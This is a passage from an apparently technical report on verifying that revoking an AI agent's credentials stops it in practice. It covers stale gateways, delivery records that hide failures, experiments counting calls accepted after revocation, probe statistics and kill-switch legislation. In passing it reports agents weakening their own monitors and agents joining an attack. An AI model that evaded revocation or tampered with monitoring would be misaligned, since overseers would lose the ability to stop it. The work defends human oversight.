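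One refusal is enough to confirm a weaker promise, that some gateway will eventually refuse the agent. But that promise is nearly useless, because in Leon's tests some requests still succeeded after others with the same deleted key had been refused.

| Promise | Can a finite test refute it? | Can a finite test confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| No gateway accepts a call more than 60 seconds after revocation | Yes, with one late acceptance | No |
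| Every gateway eventually stops accepting the agent for good | No | No |
| Some gateway eventually refuses the agent | No | Yes, with one refusal |

A promise that there is a maximum delay, without saying what it is, has the same defect as "eventually". If a tester finds a delay of 23 minutes, the vendor can answer that the maximum is 30. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) analyzes a system's longest response time in a similar way. One slow response disproves a claim that the maximum is lower, but no finite record can rule out a slower response later. A test of revocation therefore gives only a lower limit on the worst delay. The upper limit has to come from the operator's promise, which further tests can disprove if it is false.

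### Formal verification

A mathematical proof can cover every possible execution of a program. According to *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), one typically proves a safety property by finding an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. To prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity that keeps falling until the promised event happens. A proof can therefore establish that an event will eventually happen, which no finite test can do. *Reactive Safety* (2011) makes the same contrast between proof methods and monitors that watch a running system.

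A proof can also rule out the update path as a source of failure if the gateway fails closed. Suppose the issuer publishes a signed list of revoked tokens every few seconds, and every list published more than 10 seconds after a token is revoked includes that token. A gateway accepts a call only if its copy of the list is at most 60 seconds old by its own clock and doesn't include the agent's token. The issuer's and gateway's clocks differ by at most 1 second.

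Let c be the time when the gateway accepts a call from the revoked agent, and p the time when the issuer published the list that the gateway used. The list was at most 61 seconds old, so p is at least c − 61. It did not include the revocation, so p is at most t + 10. Together these give:

c − 61 ≤ p ≤ t + 10, so c ≤ t + 71

The window is at most 71 seconds, regardless of network speed. If someone cuts the update path, the gateway's list gets too old and the gateway refuses all calls, including those from healthy agents. The broken western gateway would then cause an outage instead of accepting a revoked agent.

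This is an advantage over testing, but the proof is about a model of the system. It assumes that the deployed gateway runs the verified code with the 60-second setting, that the clocks stay within a second of each other, and that every call passes through such a gateway. Two regions can hold the same proof even though a technician in one of them has switched a gateway to fail open to end an outage. The proof remains valid, but that gateway no longer matches the model.

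### Attestation

Attestation addresses part of this gap. Protected hardware in the gateway computes a hash of the software the machine has loaded. When a verifier sends a random number, the hardware signs it together with the hash. The verifier checks that the hash matches that of the approved version, and using a new number each time shows that the response isn't a replay of an old one. If the hash also covers the settings, the verifier can detect that someone has switched the gateway to fail open.

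Attestation would not have revealed the fault in the original example, which was in a firewall between the gateway and the issuer. The western gateway's software and settings could have been identical to those in the east, and attestation would have correctly confirmed that both regions ran approved software that failed open. Attestation is much more useful for the fail-closed gateway in the proof, because that gateway remains safe when the network fails.

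Even before anyone has revoked an agent, verified code, attestation and accurate clocks could together make a strong case that revocation would take effect within a maximum delay. But a gateway missing from the company's inventory would never receive a request for attestation, and the nightly job in the noon example could still write with the worker's own credential. The evidence would also no longer come from a file alone, since the running machine has to respond to each new challenge.

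### Expiry times

A signed token is itself a file, and an auditor can read its expiry time. If that time is 12:05, the limit applies even to gateways that receive no notice of a revocation. Singla's draft requires a lifetime for this reason and relies on it to limit how long child agents can continue after a revocation.

A token with an expiry time is the best case for relying on a file, because the gateway reads the same expiry time as the auditor. But when access ends still depends on how the gateway uses that time. It may check the expiry time on each call or only when a connection opens, and the token would be identical either way. The token also doesn't show whether the issuer will refuse to renew it. An agent whose token expires at 12:05 may get a new one at 12:04 because the issuer's renewal service hasn't received the revocation.

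A token's expiry time shows when access will end if nobody revokes the token first, provided every gateway respects that time. An administrator who needs to stop the agent at 12:01 can't tell from the token whether revoking it will take effect by then.

### Why a partial test can still do better

A live test, in which someone revokes authority in the running system and observes the calls and effects that follow, also gives only partial evidence. Liu and colleagues limit their verdict to the gateways, calls and time period they list, and make no claim about unknown gateways or future calls. Any live test has this limitation, because the promise with a deadline is a safety property that no finite test can confirm.

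A live test can nevertheless give different results in the two regions. If the tester calls all four western gateways after 12:01, the disconnected one accepts the agent and the test fails. If the tester chooses two of the four gateways at random, the chance of including the disconnected one is 50%. The auditor cannot find the disconnected gateway by checking the file, however often they repeat the check.

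The advantage lasts only as long as the result is current. Suppose both regions pass a full test in March and the firewall change happens in April. By May the company has two identical reports of a passed test, but revocation still works in only one of the regions. A stored test result records how the system behaved in March, and an auditor who treats it as evidence about May needs some reason to believe that nothing relevant has changed.

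### What a tester can take from the file

A tester still needs the declarations, because they help determine where to send the revocation, which services to call afterwards and what would count as a failure.

| Declaration | What it gives the tester | What the tester still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth metadata | Where to send the request and how to log in | Which tokens the issuer will void, and which gateways accept them |
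| Agent card | The addresses where the agent accepts calls | Where to revoke a caller's token, unless the card links to OAuth metadata |
| Policy with a maximum delay | The time after which an accepted call is a failure | Whether the limit covers delegated authority and accepted work |
| Signed revocation statement | The exact authorization revoked, and when | Which services should refuse it |

The sample card in the A2A Protocol specification, for example, lists three addresses for one agent, each for a different way of sending calls. The specification requires all three to support the same login methods, but a developer might connect only one to the revocation list. A tester who read the card would know to try the revoked token at all three.

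A tester can also learn from what the file omits. Jones and colleagues allow an issuer to leave the revocation endpoint out of its metadata, so an issuer that lists none may still be able to revoke tokens, perhaps through a button in an administrator's console. But a security tool that relies on the metadata has no address to send a revocation to, which may rule out the product for a company that wants to revoke agents automatically. If the file also lacks an introspection endpoint, the tester should ask how gateways learn that a token has been revoked. If no document gives a maximum delay, the company has to agree on one with the operator before the test. Otherwise, the operator can explain any late acceptance of a revoked token as normal propagation.

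An auditor can also find some faults by comparing files, before anyone runs a test. Suppose the policy requires revocation to take effect within 60 seconds, but the gateway's configuration file lets it keep each "valid" answer for 5 minutes. If the gateway follows that configuration, it can accept a revoked agent for almost 5 minutes, even if every update path works.

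## What a live test has to observe

Suppose the company in the noon example decides to run a live test. It has agreed with the operator on a 60-second limit and listed its gateways. The administrator revokes the agent's session. Within seconds, the issuer's console shows the session as revoked, and the receiver has acknowledged and stored the notice. A tester who stopped there would have revoked real authority in a running system without learning whether the agent can still write to the repository. Liu and colleagues set out what the tester has to observe before calling the revocation complete.

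### Six stages from the command to the outcome

They divide the path into six stages, numbered C0 to C5:

| Stage | What has happened | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0, committed | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The notice may not exist yet |
| C1, queued | The transmitter has saved a signed notice for sending | The notice may never leave |
| C2, acknowledged | The receiver has confirmed that the notice arrived | The receiver may lose it in a crash |
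| C3, stored | The receiver has checked the notice and saved it permanently | The gateways may not have received it |
| C4, enforced | Every gateway has saved a rule refusing the agent and returned a receipt | A gateway may have accepted calls before it saved the rule, or may apply the rule wrongly |
| C5, no effect | No call through these gateways took effect during the observation period | Later calls, and gateways missing from the list |

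A gateway's receipt lists the gateway, the authority, the notice, the channel that delivered the notice and the time the gateway applied it. A tester therefore can't confuse receipts for different agents' revocations.

In the standard for pushed notices, *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, Backman, Jones and colleagues tell the receiver to reply as soon as it has validated and stored a notice, and to leave any further work until after the reply. This saves the transmitter from waiting, but a receiver that follows the advice acknowledges a revocation before it has contacted any gateway to enforce it. C3 can therefore come slightly before C2, despite the numbering.

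*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) reports that the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned an acknowledgment for every message it delivered, but that applications found these acknowledgments of little use. An application needs to know whether the receiving computer acted on the message, and only the program that does so can confirm it. Gateways carry out a revocation, so their receipts come closest to that confirmation.

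On the same scale, the success code in Parecki's draft can arrive before C0 is finished, and the draft's completion notice establishes C0 at most.

Liu and colleagues call a revocation complete if the issuer has recorded it, every listed gateway enforces it, and no call through any of those gateways took effect during the observation period. In symbols:

Complete(e, W) = C0(e) ∧ [C4(g, e) ∧ C5(g, e, W) for every g in G(e)]

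Here e is the revoked authority, W is the observation period, G(e) is the set of gateways that may accept e, and ∧ means "and".

The formula leaves out C1, C2 and C3, so a gateway's refusal counts the same whether notice of the revocation arrived by the usual route, from a public log or from a neighboring gateway. Records of the middle stages still help locate faults. For example, if the receiver has stored the notice but a gateway has returned no receipt, a technician should check the connection between the two.

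C4 and C5 are both necessary. If the agent makes no calls during the observation period, the test will see no effects, even if a gateway would still have accepted a call. Requiring a receipt from every gateway guards against that false pass. But each gateway issues its own receipt, and a gateway with a badly written rule can issue one and keep accepting calls, which watching for effects can catch.

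The company also has to choose when the observation period begins. To test a 60-second limit on a revocation issued at 12:00:00, the period should begin at 12:01:00. If it began at 12:00:00, a write that a gateway accepted at 12:00:05 would make the revocation count as incomplete, even though the write fell within the limit.

### Why delivery records cannot settle the question

Liu and colleagues prove that no rule can reliably decide whether a revocation is complete from evidence that ends at C3. They compare two possible runs of the same system:

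1. In both runs, the issuer records the revocation, and the receiver acknowledges and stores the same signed notice. The evidence up to C3 is identical.
2. In the first run, the receiver passes the notice to every gateway, and the gateways refuse all the agent's calls.
3. In the second, the connection from the receiver to one gateway fails. That gateway keeps its cached approval and accepts a call, which takes effect.
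4. A rule that uses only the evidence up to C3 must give both runs the same verdict. "Complete" is wrong about the second run, and any other verdict fails to confirm the first.

The argument about two regions with identical files also applies here, even though these records are fresh and come from a real revocation. A live test is therefore not enough if the tester checks only how far the revocation notice got.

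The proof assumes that the receiver can lose contact with a gateway after storing the notice, and that the gateway then carries on as before. If every gateway failed closed when it lost contact, or if something guaranteed delivery within a fixed time, records up to C3 could be enough, but the tester would need evidence that the gateways behave that way.

### Breaking one connection on purpose

Liu and colleagues set up this failure on 16 machines rented from AWS to see whether it looks normal in real software. Eight ran gateways. The others ran the identity server Keycloak, Keycloak's database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, a program that sent calls and a program that controlled the fault. Receiver A passed notices to gateways 1 to 4, and receiver B to gateways 5 to 8.

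In this experiment, the calling program sent a fixed set of 225 calls, with no AI model involved. These corresponded to calls an agent had made in earlier benchmark runs. The researchers had not kept the contents of the original calls, so 112 of the new calls each created a harmless file and the other 113 each added a database row.

The fault was a firewall rule on receiver B's machine. It blocked the connections through which the receiver updates gateways and nothing else.

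The experiment had 30 blocks, each with three phases. In the normal phase, both receivers could reach their gateways. In the fault phase, the firewall rule was active, and in the recovery phase the researchers removed it. Half the blocks began with the normal phase and half with the fault, in case the order mattered. Every phase opened a real Keycloak session, ended it, waited for the gateways to reach the expected state and then sent all 225 calls. The researchers ran the whole experiment twice, on separately set-up machines, and both runs gave these totals:

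| Phase | Calls accepted | Effects | Receiver B's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 of 6,750 | 0 | Notice stored, receipts from four gateways |
| Fault | 3,360 of 6,750 | 3,360 | Notice stored, no receipts |
| Recovery | 0 of 6,750 | 0 | Notice stored, receipts from four gateways |

During the fault, receiver B acknowledged and stored every notice. A tester who checked only C0 to C3 would have passed all 30 fault phases, even though the revoked authority created 1,680 files and 1,680 database rows during them.

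In each fault phase, the gateways accepted 112 of the 225 calls, or 49.78%. This percentage depends on how many gateways each receiver served. Each of the eight gateways received 28 calls, except one under receiver A, which received 29. The four gateways under receiver B therefore received 112 calls, and they accepted all of them. If receiver B had served only one gateway, the figure would have been 28 calls, or about 12%. Liu and colleagues calculated the 112 before the experiment began, and they warn against reading the percentage as a failure rate for revocation. The experiment did not measure how often receivers lose contact with gateways in real companies.

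For the same reason, 60 blocks with identical results are not 60 independent pieces of evidence. They show that the researchers could repeat the setup, but a hundred more would add little.

A gateway that has not received notice of a revocation will predictably keep accepting the agent, and showing this did not require 16 machines. The more useful finding is that widely used identity software, sending notices by a standard method, produced a clean delivery record while this was happening. The missing receipts and the counted effects identified exactly the four gateways that the fault had isolated.

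The zeros in the normal phase don't measure how many calls would have succeeded while the revocation notice was still on its way, because the program sent no calls until all eight gateways had applied the revocation. To measure its revocation window, a company also has to send calls before the gateways have all applied the revocation.

### Why everything else has to keep working

The experiment depends on the firewall rule leaving every other connection open. If the rule had also stopped calls from reaching the gateways, or cut the gateways off from the file service, no files would have appeared, and the tester might have attributed their absence to the revocation instead of the outage. If the rule had blocked Keycloak from reaching receiver B, Keycloak would have received no acknowledgment, and anyone reading its log could have spotted the fault. The experiment would then not have tested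 failures that delivery records hide.

The machines also had to keep sending in their evidence and synchronizing their clocks, which the researchers required to agree within 10 milliseconds. If a fault stopped a gateway from reporting, a call it had accepted could look as if it had never been made.

In the recovery phase, the researchers removed the rule blocking the connection, and the same gateways then refused the same calls. The blocked connection therefore explains the earlier acceptances better than permanent damage to a gateway would. The recovery calls used new names for their files and rows so that leftovers from the fault phase would not add to the count.

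In the main experiment, the gateways under receiver A refused every call in all three phases. These results alone don't show that the gateways would have accepted the agent before its revocation, because a gateway that refuses everybody would have produced the same result. In the smaller test with two policy engines, the researchers controlled for this by first sending all 225 calls while the authority was still in force, and all of them took effect. In both experiments, 112 calls got through. This match is not further confirmation, because the fault in the smaller test affected the engine for files, and 112 of the calls happened to be file calls.

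The evidence is also narrow because all 16 machines were in one cloud region, and Liu and colleagues tried only one version of Keycloak and one kind of fault. They wrote the gateways, the receivers and the adapter for Keycloak's notices themselves. The smaller test used policy engines from an independent project, so a quirk of the homemade gateways is a less likely explanation for the results, but that test ran on a single machine and still used the researchers' adapter. A commercial gateway that fails closed would probably have refused the calls.

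### An agent that chooses its own calls

A fixed list of calls can't show what an agent does when a gateway refuses a call. To observe this, Liu and colleagues used an agent from an existing benchmark, *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), without changing its code. Each task in the benchmark starts with a prepared set of files or data. The model calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next call, until it gives an answer without calling a tool. A separate program then checks whether the files or data meet the task's requirements.

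Liu and colleagues ran ten of these tasks twice under each of three conditions, for a total of 60 runs. In the first condition, the agent kept its authority. In the second, they revoked the authority and the revocation notice reached the gateways. In the third, they revoked it but blocked the last connection. Whenever they revoked the authority, they held back the result of the agent's first tool call until both receivers had verified the notice, so the agent could not make its second call before the notice had arrived.

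The 145 effects mentioned earlier were 66 file changes and 79 database changes, and they came from 16 of the 20 runs with the blocked connection. In two other runs, the agent made further calls that changed nothing, and in the remaining two it stopped after its first call.

The agent also stopped after its first call in three of the 20 runs in which the notice reached the gateways. The researchers recorded these as "no exposure" and did not count them as successes, because no gateway had to refuse anything. Any tester who uses a real agent should do the same, because counting such runs as successes would make revocation look more effective than it is.

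The 31 refused calls and 344 accepted ones also don't show that the failed revocation multiplied the agent's activity by 11. An agent has little reason to continue after a refusal, but a result gives it something to work with, so the two groups soon faced different situations. In two further runs, after the researchers had repaired the connection, the gateways refused all eight later calls.

The agent completed its task in only 4 of the 60 runs. This is roughly what to expect from gpt-4.1-mini, which passed 3.33% of the file tasks and 9.52% of the database tasks in tests by Wu and colleagues. A failed attempt can still cause harm, for example by overwriting a file. But the failures may have raised the number of calls, since Wu and colleagues found that successful runs tend to use fewer and better-chosen calls, while failed runs are often repetitive. Some of the 344 calls may therefore come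 from the model's confusion, and a stronger agent might make fewer calls and do more with each.

### Counting effects where they happen

In all of these experiments, Liu and colleagues counted effects at the file store and the database instead of relying on the gateways' replies. For the fixed calls, they checked a list of the files and a digest of the database rows against expected values. For the free agent, they computed a fingerprint of all the files, which changes if any file changes, and read the position in the database's change log.

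A gateway's replies are weaker evidence because the gateway is part of what the test is checking. A faulty gateway might return an error after it has forwarded the write, or accept a call that the file service then fails to carry out. Some writes never pass through the gateway. In the noon example, the repository's gateways could refuse every call from the agent while the nightly job still writes its summary at 02:00. The tester would find that write only by looking in the database.

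The tester also has to tell the agent's writes from everyone else's. In the main experiment, each database row carried a label for the run, the phase and the call that created it. A company could similarly give each test call a unique marker. Without one, a new row in a busy table is weak evidence that the agent wrote it.

An agent's own report is worse evidence than a gateway's. *AgentTriage* (2026), a system for diagnosing security failures in agents, gives an example in which an untrusted request leads an agent to write to a forbidden file. The model's final message can't show whether the write happened or was only proposed. The log kept by the software running the agent is better evidence, because it records the call and then a result with the same identifier. But that result comes from the tool, so a revocation test should also check the file.

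Some effects don't appear even in the database. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents against manipulative users, includes a tool that sends a password-reset link to an email address. Sending the link leaves the local database unchanged, but a stranger who receives it may be able to take over the account. The benchmark therefore checks the agent's calls as well as the final state of the data. A company whose agents send email or make payments would also need records from the mail server or the payment provider.

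Reading data also leaves no change to find. Of the 344 calls that the gateways accepted from the free agent, 199 changed neither a file nor the database. The formula's last condition covers only effects, but an agent that reads customer records after its revocation may do more harm than one that creates an empty file. The program that Liu and colleagues wrote to apply the formula treats any accepted call as a violation. This stricter rule is better for an agent with access to private data.

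### When a tester may call a revocation complete

This program, called a monitor, requires the tester to fix the list of gateways, the list of calls and the observation period before the test. Nobody can then drop a gateway that has failed or end the period just before a late write. Nobody could know the free agent's calls in advance, so the researchers gave the monitor the calls that the agent had actually made, which makes the monitor's verdicts on those runs weaker.

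The monitor gives one of four verdicts:

- **Complete**, if every gateway has returned a receipt, the tester has observed the result of every call, the period has ended, and no gateway accepted a call.
- **Partial**, if receipts are missing.
- **Indeterminate**, if the receipts are in but evidence about effects is missing.
- **Violated**, if a gateway accepted a call or a call took effect.

A later receipt does not change a verdict of "violated". Suppose a gateway accepts a write from the agent at 12:03 and returns its receipt for the revocation at 12:10. The receipt shows that the gateway now enforces the revocation, and the monitor records this. But the agent's file is still in the repository, and someone has to decide what to do with it. If the late receipt could clear the violation, a revocation that missed the agreed 60-second limit would pass once the tester had waited long enough.

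The monitor accepts the records the tester supplies for the first three stages without checking them with the issuer, and it relies on nobody having altered its stored evidence. It is also slow to save evidence. On one machine, it took 3.8 seconds to save receipts from 1,024 gateways and 10.2 seconds to save the results of 10,000 calls, but nearly always less than 26 milliseconds to reach a verdict. That speed is acceptable for an occasional test, but a company that wanted a verdict on every revocation would have to save the evidence in batches.

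Liu and colleagues used eight of the monitor's test cases to compare three rules for declaring a revocation complete. By their definition, only one of the eight revocations was complete:

| Rule | Correctly declared complete | Wrongly declared complete |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver has stored the notice | 1 | 7 |
| Every gateway has returned a receipt | 1 | 5 |
| The monitor's full set of conditions | 1 | 0 |

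The monitor's perfect score was almost certain in advance, because the researchers wrote these cases to test the monitor and took the right answers from the same definition it applies. The scores of the other two rules depend on which cases the researchers included, so they can't be read as error rates.

The receipt rule's five errors differ in seriousness. In one case the observation period was still open, and in another the evidence about effects was missing. The rule declared success too early in both, but the revocation might have turned out to be complete. In the other three, the evidence showed a violation even though every gateway had returned a receipt, so a tester who collected only receipts would have passed them all.

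## Testing revocation in production, and what a pass shows

The company in the noon example can test its own systems by revoking an agent created for the purpose. This test agent needs only harmless permissions, such as writing to an empty folder in the repository and to a spare table in the database. An operator could proceed like this:

1. List every gateway and service that should refuse the agent, in every region, and every credential that the agent holds or has passed on.
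2. Create the test agent and an identical control agent, which nobody will revoke.
3. Have both agents call every gateway on the list, and check in the repository and the database that their writes arrived.
4. Revoke the test agent with the command an administrator would use in an emergency, and note the time.
5. Send probes from both agents to every gateway once a second for ten minutes. A probe is a harmless call, here a write with a unique label.
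6. From an account that neither agent can use, watch the folder and the table for the test agent's labels.
7. For each gateway, record the last probe it accepted from the test agent and the first one it refused after that.
8. Give the test agent a new grant, check that it works again and that its old token still fails, and repeat the test at a different time.

### Preparing the list and the agents

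The list in step 1 takes the most work. Saul (2026), who manages AWS's incident response team for customers, advises companies to catalog an AI system's execution roles, API keys, service accounts, delegation tokens and trust relationships between services before any incident occurs.

An operator can check the list of gateways against traffic records. Suppose the list has 40 gateways and the records show 30, of which 27 are on the list and three are not. If the records are a fair sample, the list covers about 90% of all gateways, so there are about 44 in total, and one or two appear in neither the list nor the records. The real total may be higher, because a forgotten gateway probably handles little traffic and is easy to miss in both.

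The test agent should get its authority from the same issuer, in the same form and by the same route as the company's real agents. Its token must stay valid until the probes finish, because gateways will refuse an expired token even if revocation has failed. If the company's tokens last only five minutes, the agent should also try to renew its token after the revocation, to check that the issuer refuses.

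The control agent helps distinguish revocation from an outage. If a gateway refuses both agents, the test agent's refusals there are not evidence that revocation worked. The calls in step 3 also fill the gateways' caches. A gateway with no cached approval has to check with the issuer, so it may refuse a revoked agent sooner than a gateway that has one.

Probing once a second shows when access ended to within about a second. With a probe every 10 seconds, a gateway might accept one at 12:00:55 and refuse the next at 12:01:05, and the tester couldn't tell whether the gateway had met the 60-second limit. A single probe at 12:01:01 could also miss a cache that restarts its expiry timer at every read, because the agent's cached approval may expire during the minute without requests before the probe.

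The best records for step 6 are the logs of the system that receives the writes. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga recommends keeping these logs out of the agent's reach, because agents have weakened their own monitors.

### Adding faults on purpose

The basic test covers a day when everything else works. Four more cases cover failures that an administrator could meet during an incident:

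| Case | What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lost notice | Blocks revocation notices to one gateway, then revokes the agent | The gateway refuses the agent within 60 seconds anyway, and an alarm reports the missing receipt |
| Restarted gateway | Waits until a gateway refuses the agent, restarts it and probes as soon as it is back | The gateway still refuses the agent |
| Sub-agent | Has the test agent start a helper before the revocation, then probes with the helper's credential | The helper loses access, unless it has another valid grant |
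| Queued job | Has the test agent schedule a write for five minutes after the revocation | The database refuses the write, if that is the company's policy |

In the lost-notice case, a gateway that fails closed will also refuse the control agent. This is correct here, and it shows the operator how much live work a real loss of contact would stop. The tester should keep the block in place for longer than the gateway is allowed to use cached answers. Otherwise, the test will end before the gateway has to fail open or closed.

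The restart case detects deny lists that are held only in memory. The operator should also start a new gateway after the revocation to check that it receives a copy of the list.

Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this kind of test a "stand-down drill" and says organizations must run it with agents working together. It cites a July 2026 incident in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents, part of a larger group that was meant to work separately, took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. A tester could let the revoked agent ask the control agent to write on its behalf. If the control agent does so, no gateway has failed, but the test has shown that revoking one agent may not end the work. The sub-agent case also needs a second run, in which the helper has an independent grant, to check that the revocation leaves that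 grant in place.

The company has to decide before the test whether a queued job should run. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which revocation prevents new use of the authority but leaves existing obligations in place, such as a purchase that a seller has already accepted. A company could reasonably want the purchase to go through and the nightly write to fail. Wang and colleagues also suggest injecting out-of-date credentials, delayed approvals and duplicate requests. They give constructed examples but no experiment measuring how many faults the method finds.

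### How many probes are enough

The company's eight gateways each have their own address, so a tester can probe every one of them. A cloud service may instead put many servers behind one address, and a load balancer chooses which server handles each call. Suppose a share *p* of the servers are stale, meaning that they have not received the revocation and still accept the agent. If each of *n* probes lands on a server at random, the chance that all of them miss the fault is:

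P(miss) = (1 − p)^n

With 5% of the servers stale, 20 probes miss the fault with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. Rarer faults need many more probes:

| Share of servers that are stale | Chance that 20 probes miss them | Probes needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

The same formula gives an upper bound after a clean test. Suppose the service refuses all of 300 probes sent after the 60-second deadline. Setting the chance of a miss to 5% and solving for *p* gives:

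p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If no probe finds a stale server, the 95% upper limit on the share of stale servers is approximately 3 divided by the number of probes. With 300 probes, that limit is 1%. If more than 1% of the servers were stale, at least 95 of every 100 such tests would have found one. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that revocation works, because that chance also depends on how common such faults are. Even 1% may be too many if the agent keeps retrying.

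Probing each known gateway directly is far more efficient than sending probes to a shared address. If one of eight gateways is stale, eight probes to the shared address miss it about 34% of the time, because some gateways get several probes and others get none. One probe to each gateway always reaches the stale one.

### When probes are not independent

The formula assumes that the load balancer chooses a server independently for each probe. Many load balancers use sticky routing, which keeps sending a client to the same server, often because that server already holds the client's session. All 300 probes from one client may then reach the same server. In that case, if 5% of the servers are stale, the chance of missing the fault is 95%, however many probes the client sends.

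Spreading the probes over 10 clients still leaves a large chance of a miss. If each client sends 30 probes to its own randomly assigned server, that chance is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If all 300 probes were independent, it would be about 1 in 5 million. To bring the chance below 5%, the tester needs 59 clients with independently assigned servers, and one probe from each is enough.

For each probe to be assigned to a server independently, the tester has to change whatever the load balancer uses to choose the server. This may be the client's connection, its network address or a cookie. If it is the token, the tester needs many test agents with separate tokens. It is safer to have each server include its name in the reply or in a log, so that the tester can count how many different servers the probes reached.

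Stale servers may also be concentrated in one region. If a region has lost its connection to the issuer, every server there may be stale while all the others are up to date. A tester who probes only healthy regions will miss the fault, so each region needs its own sample. If the tester divides 300 probes equally among four regions and the service refuses them all, the upper bound for each region is about 4%. Lowering that bound to 1% in every region takes about 1,200 probes in total.

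The number of revocations tested matters as well as the number of probes, because all 300 probes in one test examine the result of a single revocation. If the issuer loses the notice for 1 revocation in 100, a single test has a 99% chance of missing that fault, even with a million probes. Ten clean tests on separate revocations give an upper bound of about 26% on the share of revocations that fail. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 clean tests, which is nearly six years of weekly testing, or less than two weeks if a program revokes a fresh test agent every hour. These figures also assume that the tests are independent. Hourly tests run during one quiet fortnight might all miss a fault that appears only under heavy load.

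### What a pass leaves out, and when to test again

A pass applies only to the gateways on the list, and sending them more probes won't reveal a gateway missing from it. It also applies only to the kind of credential tested, since other kinds may take much longer to stop working, as Leon found with Google's keys.

A configuration change can make the result obsolete within hours. The operator should repeat the test and compare the list with traffic records again after any change that could affect the path of a revocation, such as a new gateway or region, a different cache setting, a software update, a firewall change or a new type of credential.

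Testing after known changes doesn't help with changes that nobody notices, so the company also needs a regular schedule. Suppose such faults break revocation at random times, twice a year on average. A pass then has about a 96% chance of still holding after a week, but only 61% after three months. If each test finds any existing fault and technicians repair it at once, the average time with broken revocation depends on the schedule:

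| Interval between tests | Days per year with broken revocation |
|---|---|
| Three months | 78 |
| One week | 7 |
| One day | 1 |

The rate of two faults a year is invented, but a company could replace it with one from its own history. If an undetected failure would be serious, the company should automate the basic test and run it at least daily. Once automated, the test takes little effort to repeat. The fault cases need more preparation and carry more risk, so a company might run them every few months and after major changes.

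### Limiting the damage from a test

The basic test puts little load on the system. Two agents that each probe eight gateways once a second for ten minutes make 9,600 calls, which one busy agent making 50 calls a second would reach in just over three minutes. The greater danger is revoking too much. An operator who enters a user's identifier instead of the test agent's could stop all of that user's agents, and a cascading revocation could stop helper agents that other teams depend on. The test agent should therefore have its own account, with no shared credentials and no real agents below it.

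IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* warns that shutting down an AI model could disrupt critical services that rely on it. In the article, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends dividing agents into small local groups and giving each workload its own identity, so that administrators can restrict access through existing cloud controls. Such groups would also limit how many agents a mistaken revocation could affect.

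A separate copy of a company's systems is a good place to try the fault cases first, because it avoids the risk of testing in production. But the copy may have different firewall rules, caches and traffic. In the earlier example, the firewall fault existed only in the western region, and a test on a copy would have missed it. The company can therefore run the basic test in production and try the fault cases on one production gateway at a time, after moving live traffic to the others. Any firewall rule the tester adds should delete itself after a fixed time, in case the test program crashes. The tester should also stop the test if the control agent or any live agent unexpectedly loses access elsewhere.

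Testing with a harmless agent can't show whether the company has found all the credentials of a real one. Routine retirements let the company check this with little extra work. When it replaces the maintenance agent, an administrator can revoke the old version, try its credentials on harmless reads, and look for late writes over the next few days. The old credentials need protection until the test is over, because any that still work could be used to do damage.

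Revoking an agent that people still depend on is a harder test. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, urges defense programs to show under stress that they can revoke authority across all delegated processes, with independent records to confirm it. It also says staff must be able to continue essential work without the AI. A company that has never tried this may hesitate to revoke a suspicious agent.

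### Official requirements: a capability or an exercise

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a model, cut off users' access to it and shut it down. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and the company would have to confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify this through an audit, system records or an inspection. Because the bill requires no regular drills, the first full test of a company's shutdown system could take place during an emergency.

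The bill gives companies some reason to test voluntarily. Its definition of a reportable incident excludes events during structured testing, and a technical defect that breaks the rules is not a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. But the required capability concerns the model and the people using it, so a company could stop the model completely and still leave an agent's nightly job in another firm's scheduler.

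Congress had not passed the bill by 6 August 2026. That day, Representative Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors, called on Congress to pass it within the year in a post from his office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). In the autumn, IT Brew still described the bill as a proposal, along with a Senate bill for an "emergency button" announced in September.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The article sets no maximum delay and requires no periodic drill. Separate rules in the Act require providers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, but don't mention revoking credentials.

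Three U.S. agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, go further in a voluntary guide published on 16 October 2026. It is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), its ten practices include running drills and revoking credentials that an agent accessed during an incident. Before restarting agents, the organization should verify that shutdown mechanisms and permission restrictions work, and that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should test their controls before deploying them, using both people and AI systems as attackers,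 but should use AI attackers only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems.

These voluntary recommendations call for evidence from running controls. The lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar objects that the guide's list of layers to monitor covers the model, its software, the host machine and the network, but leaves out identity, OAuth grants and API tokens. Mitiga sells security services, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but this gap matters for revocation. An operator who monitored only the four listed layers could miss successful calls made with a revoked token from another machine.

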